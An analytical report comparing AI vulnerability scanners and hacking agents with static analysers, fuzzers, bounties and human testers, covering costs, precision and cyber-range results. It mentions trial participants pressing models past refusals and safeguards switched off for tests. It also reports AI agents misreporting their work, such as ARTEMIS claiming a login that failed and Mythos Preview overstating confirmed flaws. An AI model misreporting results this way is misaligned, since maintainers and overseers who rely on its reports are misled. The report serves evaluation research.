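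A test is easier still if it shows the model only the flawed function. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* tested eight small, cheap models on one of Mythos Preview's discoveries, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Fort, who wrote the piece, works for AISLE, which sells an AI scanner and argues that the system around a model matters more than the model. Fort gave the models only the flawed function and told them that a crucial length came from a network packet, which an attacker could control. All eight found the flaw, but a model that called every function flawed would have done equally well. After a reader on social media suggested trying the patched version, Fort ran six of the models on it three times each. They reported a flaw that wasn't there in 12 of the 18 runs.

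Showing a model only the flawed function also spares it the work of searching. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test in which three leading models looked for the same FreeBSD flaw eight times each. They named the right function as their main finding in 2 of 24 attempts when they saw the whole file, and in all 24 when they saw only the function. A scanner could legitimately show a model a program's functions one at a time, but it would have to include all the sound functions too, and every false alarm would have to count.

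### Head-to-head on whole projects

The most direct comparison is a study by Li and colleagues, whose first version, from January 2026, tested five detectors built on language models against the static analysers CodeQL and Semgrep. The AI detector RepoAudit found 27 of 64 known flaws in the Linux kernel, while CodeQL and Semgrep found none. In a test on four kinds of flaw in Java projects, IRIS, which adds a language model to CodeQL, found 38 of 110. CodeQL alone found 17 of 108, and Semgrep found 7 of 110.

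The researchers then ran the tools on current versions of real projects, where nobody knew what flaws existed, and checked up to ten warnings per tool and project by hand. In the C and C++ projects, 2 of the 67 sampled warnings from RepoAudit, the AI detector, were real, compared with 5 of CodeQL's 34. RepoAudit had much higher recall but lower precision. The difference in precision is uncertain because four of CodeQL's five real findings came from one project.

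The difference in recall is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers gave RepoAudit the relevant sources and sinks for the known flaws, while CodeQL had to rely on its built-in rules. They attributed 62 of CodeQL's 64 misses to functions that those rules did not cover. An expert might have closed much of the gap by writing rules for the kernel's own functions, though writing them takes time and skill that many attackers and developers don't have.

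A revised version of the study added two more static analysers and two general agents, Codex and Claude Code, with models from 2026. The two agents had the highest recall on 265 known flaws. However, 5,896 of 6,442 warnings sampled across all the tools (92%) were false. The lowest share of false warnings for any tool was 9% in C and C++ and 32% in Java. Codex, one of the tools under test, helped to label the warnings, and people checked a sample of its labels.

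### How the ranking depends on the measure

*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) compared 15 scanners on 26 Python applications built with deliberate vulnerabilities for teaching and competitions. The test contained 676 flaws and 120 traps (safe code that looked dangerous). Pellew and Raza sell one of the scanners, Kolega.Dev. The table shows six of the 15 scanners, and its last column is one divided by precision.

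| Scanner | Type | Recall | Precision | Findings per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | AI security product | 81% | 39% | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General AI model | 50% | 79% | 1.3 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | General AI model | 26% | 93% | 1.1 |
| Semgrep | Static analyser | 18% | 21% | 4.9 |
| Snyk Code | Static analyser | 17% | 28% | 3.5 |
| SonarQube | Static analyser | 7% | 61% | 1.6 |

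Kolega.Dev has the best recall, and Grok has the best precision. SonarQube, which misses 93% of the flaws, is more precise than Kolega.Dev because it reports so little. Pellew and Raza rank the scanners by F3, a score that gives recall nine times the weight of precision, and their own product, Kolega.Dev, beats Sonnet by 73 to 52. On F1, which weights the two equally, Sonnet wins by 61 to 52. They justify F3 by arguing that a missed flaw can lead to a breach, whereas a false alarm only takes up some of an analyst's time. That is reasonable for a defender, who has to fix every flaw, but an attacker needs just one and will care more about how many findings to try before one works.

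Sonnet and Grok beat all three static analysers on both precision and recall, so they would lead however the two measures were weighted. But these applications have about one flaw in every 30 lines, far more than ordinary software, and the models may have seen them in training. If flaws were ten times rarer and each tool raised the same number of false alarms per line, Sonnet's precision would fall from 79% to about 27%, and Semgrep's from 21% to between 2% and 3%. Sonnet would still lead, but most of its findings would be false. All the tools ran with default settings, which probably hurt the static analysers most.

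A much smaller test of WordPress plugins had a similar result. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), an AI system found three of four known flaws, while the free edition of Semgrep found none of them and reported 19 other issues. However, *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026), which used the Python analyser Bandit as its baseline, reported many false positives and very low accuracy for three weaker models running on a local server.

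AISLE's *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small or cheap models on 95 real flaws from eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and the file-transfer program curl. Each model searched four times, and the best found 65 of the flaws (68%). On average, the models reported 3.4 distinct findings for each flaw they rediscovered. When they wrote a briefing on the code before searching, the average rose to 4.1, but the share of flaws found barely improved.

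Those averages make the models look more efficient than they would be in practice. Simecek and colleagues gave each model only the one to seven files involved in the flaw. Searching other files would have added findings but no rediscovered flaws. The researchers did not check the unmatched findings, some of which may be real, and they say the benchmark measures neither precision nor false positive rate.

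All of them worked for AISLE, whose AI system had originally discovered all 95 flaws. Vlcek's *Attackers Are Using AI to Find Vulnerabilities in Your Code*, a marketing post for the company, says that the best static analyser, Snyk Code, found only 12.1% of them. The HoF-Bench paper does not report that test, and 12.1% of 95 is not a whole number. The comparison would favour AI in any case, because an AI system had found all of these flaws, while static analysis had missed them for years, much as fuzzers had missed the old flaws.

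### Checking findings before people see them

Newer AI scanners check their own findings, which could change the comparison more than better detection would. In *OpenAnt*, Korda and Evron (2026) describe a free scanner from their company, Knostic, that narrows the search in stages. Conventional static analysis first discards functions that outside input can't reach. From those left, a language model picks out the exposed functions and looks for flaws in them. The model then takes the role of an attacker with only a web browser and no special privileges, and tries to work out an attack step by step. Finally, it writes an attack program and runs it in an isolated environment.

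| Stage | Eight projects | OpenSSL only |
|---|---|---|
| All functions | 64,132 | 15,232 |
| Reachable from outside | 2,281 | 390 |
| Exposed to attack | 586 | 49 |
| Flagged as possibly flawed | 376 | 28 |
| Survived the simulated attacker | 190 | 3 |
| Attack program worked | 144 | 1 |

If only flaws with a working attack count as real, precision rose from 38% when the model first flagged them to 76% after the simulated attack. Precision was again higher where the base rate of flaws was higher. Half of the flags in Flowise, a young project with many flaws, led to a working attack, compared with one of 28 in OpenSSL, which experts have examined for decades.

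Korda and Evron did not check whether the 186 findings that the simulated attacker rejected were false, so the gain in precision may have come with some loss of recall. The model also builds the environment where it tests its attack, so a success there is weaker evidence than a developer confirming the flaw. Korda and Evron also did not run a static analyser for comparison. The later stages could check CodeQL's warnings just as well as the model's own, so a fair test would apply the same checks to both, so that any improvement from checking is not attributed to AI detection.

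Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) gives a further reason to combine AI with static analysis. Claude Opus 4.8, with a carefully written prompt, had a precision of 71% but a recall of 13%. Semgrep's own product uses static analysis to list the places in a program worth examining, then passes them to the same model one by one. It had a precision of 69% and a recall of 44%. The model was good at judging code but poor at deciding where to look. Semgrep is again testing something it sells, and it didn't include its ordinary rule-based analyser, so the results don't show how much the model added.

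The number of false alarms is still missing for the best-known AI discoveries. Anthropic reported how often security contractors agreed with Mythos Preview's severity ratings, but Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that it did not publish how often the model wrongly flagged sound code before any filtering. One count comes from Daniel Stenberg, who received the findings for curl, the project he leads. According to Axios, he reported one low-severity bug, several false positives and another issue that the project considered insignificant. Curl had already had years of fuzzing, static analysis and human review, so few flaws were left to find, and even a detector with a very low false positive rate would have had poor precision on it.

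## What does a confirmed vulnerability cost?

A false alarm costs money because somebody has to check it. This work is called triage, and the price of a discovery should include it, along with the cost of every run that found nothing:

Cost per confirmed finding = (all computing cost + number of reports × review cost per report) ÷ number of confirmed findings

Suppose a search costs $20,000 and produces 100 reports, each of which costs $200 to review. The total is $40,000. If half the reports are real (a precision of 50%), each real flaw costs $800. If only a tenth are real, each costs $4,000.

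Cheaper computing reduces only the cost of the search. Even if the search were free, the reviews would still cost $20,000, so each real flaw would cost $400 at 50% precision and $2,000 at 10%. As models become cheaper to run, the cost per real flaw depends more on their precision and on how long a report takes to check.

### The OpenBSD search

The run in which Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, according to Carlini and colleagues. The whole search took about 1,000 runs and cost under $20,000, or at most about $20 a run. They warn that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody could tell beforehand which run would succeed. If each run had one chance in 1,000 of finding the flaw, finding it again would cost about $20,000 on average, and a second batch of 1,000 runs would have a 37% chance of missing it.

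On the other hand, $20,000 overstates the cost of a typical finding, because the same search produced several dozen others. If we assume 40 findings in all, the computing cost was at most $500 each. Carlini and colleagues do not say how many of the others proved real or what it cost to review them, so nobody outside Anthropic can complete the formula.

The several hundred runs in the FFmpeg search cost roughly $10,000. Triage was easier than usual because a sanitizer confirmed each crash automatically, and Carlini and colleagues had not yet seen a false positive. But a sanitizer doesn't show whether a memory error is dangerous, and findings it can't confirm, such as most logic errors, cost more to review.

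### Competitions, fuzzers, audits and bounties

In August 2025 DARPA announced that the systems in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge had cost about $152 per competition task. Tasks did not correspond one-to-one with flaws. In DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a success could be an input that triggers a flaw, a patch, a verdict on a static analyser's warning, or a bundle linking such items, so a system that found and repaired one flaw could count several successes. DARPA's comparison of the cost per task with bug bounties is therefore misleading. Software projects pay bug bounties for reports of flaws, and the payments range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands.

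Total spending was $359,000, including $82,000 on language models, according to the presentation. Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, which seems too many for seven teams that together found 54 planted flaws and 18 real ones. Dividing $82,000 by $152 gives about 540, which is more plausible, so the $152 may exclude ordinary computing. Total spending per distinct flaw was about $5,000. That includes the cost of writing patches and of several teams finding the same flaw, but not of building the systems.

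Plain fuzzing was much cheaper on the same planted flaws. Zhang and colleagues gave each harness three six-hour runs on 16 cores, which would cost at most about $14 at an assumed five cents per core-hour. If each of the 63 flaws in their analysis needed its own harness, the total comes to about $27 for each of the 34 flaws the fuzzers found.

Most of an audit's cost is expert time. In June 2026, in a collaboration with OpenAI, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl, the file-transfer program that Daniel Stenberg leads. The engineer found 22 issues, of which one had so far been confirmed as a vulnerability when Stenberg (2026) wrote *Daniel's week, June 12, 2026*. Stenberg does not give a price. If we assume the week cost $10,000, that is $10,000 per confirmed vulnerability and about $450 per issue. The engineer presumably used OpenAI's models, so an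 audit by people alone might cost more.

Curl paid researchers over $100,000 in bounties for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities between April 2019 and January 2026, or about $1,150 each, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). This average excludes the cost of failed searches, which the researchers covered themselves, and of the maintainers' time reviewing reports.

| Search | Cost per finding | Costs left out |
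|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD, 2026 | Up to $500, assuming 40 findings | Review |
| AI Cyber Challenge, 2025 | About $5,000 | Building the systems |
| Plain fuzzing of the competition's flaws, 2026 | About $27, assuming five cents per core-hour | Writing and choosing harnesses |
| AI-assisted audit of curl, 2026 | About $10,000, assuming that weekly rate | Review by curl's maintainers |
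| Curl's bounty, 2019–2026 | About $1,150 | Researchers' failed searches; review |

Only the competition and the fuzzing experiment covered the same flaws. The others involved programs of very different quality, so their costs can't be ranked. Even the competition's cost per flaw depends on the baseline. Maintainers who already run a fuzzer would want to know the cost of finding the flaws it misses. The AI systems found 22 planted flaws that fuzzing missed. Dividing the full $359,000 among those 22, and leaving out the 18 real flaws, gives about $16,000 each. Fuzzing would probably cost far more than $27 per flaw on a program that has already been fuzzed for years.

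### From candidate to repair

Anthropic runs the largest public test of what happens after an AI system reports a flaw. It shares Mythos Preview with partners through Project Glasswing and also uses its models to scan open-source software. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source scans on a dashboard and lists individual findings in a ledger. VulnCheck, a security company that sells vulnerability data, has checked the ledger several times, most recently in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The last row below comes from VulnCheck's own tracking, and the others come from the dashboard.

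| Stage | Count, early November 2026 | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any review |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Findings that outside security firms examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Real bugs, including duplicates and ones maintainers won't fix |
| Reported | 5,087 | 1,862 after outside review and 3,225 without it |
| Fixed | 629 | Findings for which maintainers released a patch |
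| Exploited | 2 | Out of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic |

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. But they reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes the ones that look most serious, so the rate may be quite different for the other 31,590 candidates. Most of the findings that reached maintainers had not gone through this review.

In May, after reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, Anthropic reported that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were both real and high or critical in severity. The same search therefore costs about 45% more per serious flaw than per real one. Maintainers gave high or critical ratings even less often. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5%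 of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

VulnCheck's main complaint is that so few flaws get fixed. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), the ledger marks 217 findings as fixed and 4,866 more as reported. Those 217 fixes are 0.6% of all 37,966 candidates. But the dashboard lists 629 fixes, which are 12% of the findings that maintainers had received. That is a fairer denominator, since nobody can fix a flaw they haven't heard about. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains why the two fix counts differ. The 629 include every released patch, whether or not the maintainer replied to Anthropic, and only 217 of those findings have the status "fixed" in the ledger.

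The trend also depends on which count is used. According to VulnCheck's review, Anthropic recorded 15 more fixes between September and November while adding nearly 12,000 candidates. Over roughly the same period, the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose from 421 to 629.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a ledger duplicate as a bug that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck is therefore probably wrong to take the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding flaws that Anthropic has yet to report. The duplicates still matter for cost, because they make up 23% of the ledger's 7,349 entries, and counting the same flaw twice makes the cost per flaw look lower than it was. Garrity's September review is better evidence for VulnCheck's worry, because it lists 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

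Repair is slow partly because of who has to do the work. Anthropic says serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly. Mozilla, which has paid staff, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Careful checking may also help. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search that verifies each finding before reporting it, and says developers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings.

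By October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity", according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). At the $200 per report assumed above, reviewing the 31,590 candidates that remained in November would cost $6.3 million. The new service, OSS Scanner, sends findings directly to projects that ask for them. This moves the cost of review from Anthropic to the maintainers without reducing it, so a cost per finding based only on Anthropic's spending would be too low.

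### What happened to curl

Curl's security team does that review for a program that Stenberg estimates has perhaps thirty billion installations. Yet when he described the workload in 2025, the team had seven members, most of whom did not work on curl full time.

By late 2024 the bounty had received 477 reports. About 15% were vulnerabilities, 19% were ordinary bugs and 65% were neither. Then people began submitting flaws that chatbots had invented. By July 2025 these were about a fifth of submissions, and Stenberg thought that reports by humans were getting worse too. The share of reports that were vulnerabilities fell below 5%.

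Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. If a typical report takes three hours of work in total, the fall in the share of reports confirmed, from 15% to 5%, raises the review time per vulnerability from 20 hours to 60. Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to invent flaws.

The false reports had almost disappeared by spring, but the workload grew. According to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), reports were arriving at more than one a day, double the 2025 rate, and most were long, detailed and made with AI. Good reports can take longer to review, since the team could often dismiss an obviously bad one in minutes. In July the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month so they could rest.

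Many of the AI findings were useful. Scans with tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more of those bugs were vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview's first scan added less. Its report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but only one was still considered a vulnerability after several hours of review. But in September, a researcher at Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. Curl rated the flaw high severity, the first at that level since October 2023, and brought forward its next release to fix it.

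OSS Scanner sent curl another 45 reports in November, and Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the team's verdicts.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a fix that would have created the flaw it described | 1 |

Precision was 11% counting only vulnerabilities and 91% counting all real bugs. The team spent three hours on each report, which works out to 27 hours per vulnerability and a little over three hours per real bug.

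VulnCheck questioned Anthropic's 94.2% partly because curl had by then decided that 19 of the first 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Most of those 19 still described real bugs, which Anthropic's rate includes even when a maintainer considers them unimportant for security. Curl had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. The 91% is therefore the closer comparison, and it roughly agrees with Anthropic's figure, although one project's reports are a small sample.

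### Why false alarms cost attackers less

If ten of the 100 reports from the earlier search are real, a maintainer has to read all 100, because any of them could describe a dangerous flaw, and then fix all ten. An attacker can stop at the first one that works. Going through the reports in random order, the attacker would reach a real flaw after about nine on average. If each report costs $200 in computing and $200 to check, the attacker would spend about $3,700 and the defenders $40,000. The cost per flaw is nearly the same for both, so the attacker saves money by stopping early.

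Checking probably takes less work for the attacker too. An attacker can try each finding automatically on a private copy of the program and keep whatever works. A maintainer also has to judge how serious the flaw is, find out which versions contain it, write a patch that doesn't break anything else, and publish a warning.

The attacker's advantage is smaller if most real flaws are useless for an attack. The 36 ordinary bugs in curl were worth fixing but were no use to an attacker. Even the high-severity flaw would work only if the victim uploaded a file of roughly the right size to a malicious server and the attacker knew details of the victim's system. Stenberg expects most attempts would just crash the program.

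Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws, about 1.4% across all software according to VulnCheck figures that the French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026. Of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, two (0.45%) were exploited. If Anthropic's flaws were as likely to be exploited as any others, about six would have been, and there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing two or fewer. VulnCheck takes the low number as evidence against the claim that Mythos-era discoveries are unusually dangerous. But many of these flaws are recent, so attackers have had little time to use them, and Anthropic reported them privately so that maintainers could fix them first. Maintainers get no such warning about a flaw that an attacker finds first, and it enters the statistics only if somebody detects the attack.

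## When should AI hacking be compared with human hackers?

Fuzzers and static analysers search for flaws and produce only crashes or warnings. An attacker still has to write an exploit, the code that turns a flaw into control of a machine, and then usually has to get from that machine to others that hold something valuable. A fuzzer can do neither, so an AI system that succeeded even once would look infinitely better by comparison. The difficulty of writing an exploit also varies greatly with the target. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, an exploit for a simple web flaw may be a few lines long and closely resemble a published one, whereas an exploit for a memory error in a browser requires close control of the program's memory.

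Many intrusions don't require a new software flaw. Most real breaches involve stolen passwords, careless settings, deceived users or outdated software, according to *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). People and tools already do this kind of work, and which of them to use as the baseline depends on the claim being made about the AI.

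| Claim about an AI system | Suitable baseline |
|---|---|
| It can do a professional's job | Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their systems, with their usual tools |
| It rivals the best hackers | Leading teams in hacking competitions |
| It gets into networks that automated attacks can't | Network scanners and ready-made attack kits, run without AI |
| It lets beginners carry out attacks | Beginners with the internet and attack kits but no AI |

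### Ten professionals on a university network

In late 2025, Lin and colleagues paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for ways into the computer science networks of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines. Each professional could work for up to ten hours over four days. The researchers also tested six existing AI agents and ARTEMIS, their own system, in which one model supervises a group of others and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. They ran two versions of ARTEMIS for 16 hours but counted only what they found in the first ten hours.

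| Contestant | Reports | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top professional | 13 | 13 | 111 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95 |
| Second professional | 8 | 8 | 90 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 53 |
| OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 39 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. This was partly because the scoring gave each valid finding points for severity and technical difficulty but took nothing off for false reports. If each false report had lost three points, ARTEMIS would have come third. It also ranked third by number of valid findings, behind two professionals who each had 13.

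The professionals made 71 reports, of which one was wrong and one was a duplicate. The two versions of ARTEMIS made 22, of which six were wrong and one was a duplicate. In one case ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password, but the server had sent it back to the login page.

Lin and colleagues compare ARTEMIS at $18 an hour with a professional at $60, but that version of ARTEMIS came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched the agents throughout, ready to stop them. At these rates, ten hours' work cost about $66 per valid finding for the better ARTEMIS, $87 for the average professional and $46 for the two professionals who each found 13. One of those two had studied the network's public side before timing began.

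Eight of the ten professionals found a device that let anyone operate Windows computers remotely. ARTEMIS, which worked by typing commands and couldn't use a graphical screen, reported minor faults in the same device but missed the serious one. It also missed a flaw in a login page that exposed users' credentials and a mail server that let anyone send messages in the university's name. Given hints, it found all of these at least once, so it seems to have had more trouble spotting promising targets than attacking them. The best professionals were also more likely to use one success to get further into the network, whereas ARTEMIS tended to report what it found and move on. However, ARTEMIS got into an old server that all ten professionals failed to get into because their browsers wouldn't load its page.

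A team would have been a much harder baseline to beat than any individual. The ten professionals found 49 distinct vulnerabilities between them, and most of these were each found by only one or two people. Even the most productive individual found only about a quarter of the total.

The trial also did not test a scanner on its own, which would have shown how many of ARTEMIS's nine findings needed AI. The university already ran a commercial scanner every month and fixed what it found, so many of the easy flaws were presumably gone. But the professionals and the agents both relied on scanning tools, and Lin and colleagues say the agents other than ARTEMIS mostly submitted the kind of flaw a scanner reports.

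The trial was shorter than most penetration tests, which last one or two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about it and allowed actions that they would normally have blocked. Ten people are too few for a useful statistical test. The models date from 2025 and are far weaker than today's, but nobody can simply repeat the trial with new ones because the university has since fixed the flaws. Lin and colleagues plan to build copies of such networks so that researchers can run the same test on later models.

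Competitions provide stronger and more motivated human opponents. At a 2026 event run by the training company Hack The Box, the best human team solved more than the best AI team, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Of the top 25 teams, 17 included AI agents, but this doesn't show that agents improved their results, since strong teams may have been more likely to include one.

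### Attackers with and without AI

A randomised trial removes that problem. RAND ran one for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, attempted three simulated attacks. Half had chatbots built on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

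On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. The estimates for completing an attack were generally not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that AI had no effect, because each skill group was small. If half the participants were novices, and a fifth of the novices without AI succeeded, a trial of this size would detect a true gain of 18 points only about 40% of the time. On the harder attacks, almost everyone failed with or without AI, so the trial had little chance of showing a difference.

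Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. The trial therefore measured models with their safeguards on. This is the right test for a public chatbot, but it probably understates what an attacker could get from an open model with its safeguards removed.

By the time RAND published the trial in May 2026, its results no longer described the AI that a beginner could use. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), from the same RAND group, reports giving the challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking. The human participants had been given eight hours. A novice who handed the whole job to this agent would have beaten nearly everyone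 in the trial, including the people who had AI. Both the models and the way of using them had changed, so the retest can't show how much of the improvement came from each.

Sperisen and colleagues also point to what novice attackers could do before AI. So-called "script kiddies" attack known flaws with code written by more skilled programmers. AI helps them little if working code for the flaw is already available, and much more if they would otherwise have to wait for someone to write it. A study that denied its control group existing attack code would exaggerate the effect of AI.

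### Simulated company networks

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. A later version succeeded in six of ten and completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

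The newest range, Zero Energy, is harder because it has stronger security controls and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models still solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The medians for GPT-6 Astra were 42.6 hours and $429.

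Some news coverage contrasted GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, of 5 hours and 18 minutes, with the five months that people had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building it. A fair comparison would use the time that skilled human attackers need to break in. Even without that figure, the costs can be roughly compared. At $60 an hour, $168 buys less than three hours of a penetration tester's time, so a person would have to break into Zero Energy within that time to cost as little as the model. That seems very unlikely for a network that took five months to design, build and secure.

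The ranges are easier to attack than real companies in one important way, because no security team is watching. A human intruder who has to avoid notice works slowly and abandons risky steps, so work that takes 20 hours on an unguarded range would probably take longer on a guarded network. Models might also slow down, or get caught. Zero Energy also had a configuration error that gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, and AISI switched off the models' safeguards.

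### Where human completion times come from

The 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate. For a larger set of short hacking tasks, AISI uses both estimated and measured human times to calculate each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in expert time, that the model completes with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. It had only a few human timings for the six longest tasks, which take eight hours or more.

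A measured time also depends on what happens to failed attempts. Suppose ten experts try a task with an eight-hour limit. Four of them finish, after two, three, four and five hours, and the other six run out of time. The same trial then supports three different answers:

- The fastest expert took 2 hours.
- Those who finished took 3.5 hours on average.
- The median expert needed more than 8 hours.

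Cybench, a widely used set of competition puzzles, takes the first approach, using the time of the first team to solve each puzzle. The RAND trial took the second when it compared speeds. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant and the figure leaves out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower novices to finish, their times would have reduced the apparent gain. AISI does not say in its post how it counted experts who gave up. Leaving them out would make the tasks look shorter than they are and understate the models' abilities, since the models' failures are counted.

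Estimates are weaker still because they don't come with a spread of measured times from several people, which would show how far to trust the average. Someone who already knows the solution may also forget how many dead ends a newcomer would explore. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on predicting human completion times, includes a prompt for a language model to estimate how many minutes an experienced researcher would need for each Cybench puzzle. The prompt suggests five to ten hours for expert challenges, so the answers partly reflect numbers the researchers supplied.

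Errors in the estimates of human times distort the trend if they grow with the length of the task, and the longest tasks have the fewest measurements. If every estimate were double the true time, every model's time horizon would be doubled too, and the rate of progress would look the same. In February 2026 AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, going from one hour to eight takes three doublings, or about 14 months. If the one-hour estimates were right but the tasks estimated at eight hours really took experts four, the models would have made only two doublings in that time, or one every seven months.

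Mythos Preview later completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so they can no longer show where its limit lies.

AISI also grades tasks by the experience they seem to require, as its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. "Apprentice" tasks call for roughly one to three years in cybersecurity and "expert" tasks for ten or more. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert tasks. Real experts don't solve every such task either, and their success rate could be higher or lower than 73%, so this result doesn't show whether the model falls short of an expert.

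### Why an earlier model is a poor substitute

AI companies often compare a new model with the one before it. Carlini and colleagues did this by testing whether models could exploit flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Mozilla had already fixed these flaws in the next version. Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the experiment was repeated with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and partly succeeded in 29 other attempts.

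The increase from 2 to 181 exploits is strong evidence of progress in AI, since it is far too large to be luck. But no human tried the same flaws, so the result doesn't show how Mythos Preview compares with human hackers. If a good exploit developer could have handled nearly all of the flaws in a week each, the model mainly made the work faster and cheaper, but if most developers would have failed on most of them, it did something that few people can do. The result also counts successful attempts, so the 181 exploits may cover far fewer flaws.

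Another of Anthropic's observations is more informative about beginners. Engineers at the company with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a flaw that would let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, and had a complete exploit by morning. Anthropic did not test what the engineers could have done without the model, but very few people with their background could have done this overnight.

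In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* made the same kind of comparison between models. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in real software that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. This comparison has at least an indirect human baseline, because nobody had reported those flaws before. But the flaws are a biased sample, like the old ones that survived fuzzing.

OpenAI's safety threshold for hacking doesn't require a human comparison, which is useful when models improve faster than researchers can recruit testers. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, for instance, it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. This threshold still depends on a judgment about people, since a system counts as hardened largely because skilled attackers find it difficult to break into.

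The Firefox experiment would be fairly easy to complete. Anthropic could give the same flaws to several professional exploit developers, allow each a fixed number of days, and report how many distinct flaws each person and each model exploited.

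## How much does AI add to internet search on biology tasks done at a computer?

Reports on AI and biological weapons use two human baselines and often conflate them. One is experts' scores on a set of questions, and the other is what people achieve on a task with internet search. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) uses experts as the baseline for what a model knows and the internet as the baseline for how much the model helps, because the internet is the alternative most people can easily use.

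The UK's AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write workable instructions for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. This result measures uplift because it compares novices who have AI with novices who don't. The institute also reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models beat its expert baseline on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology by up to 60%, but that result doesn't measure uplift because it compares models with scientists.

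### The Virology Capabilities Test

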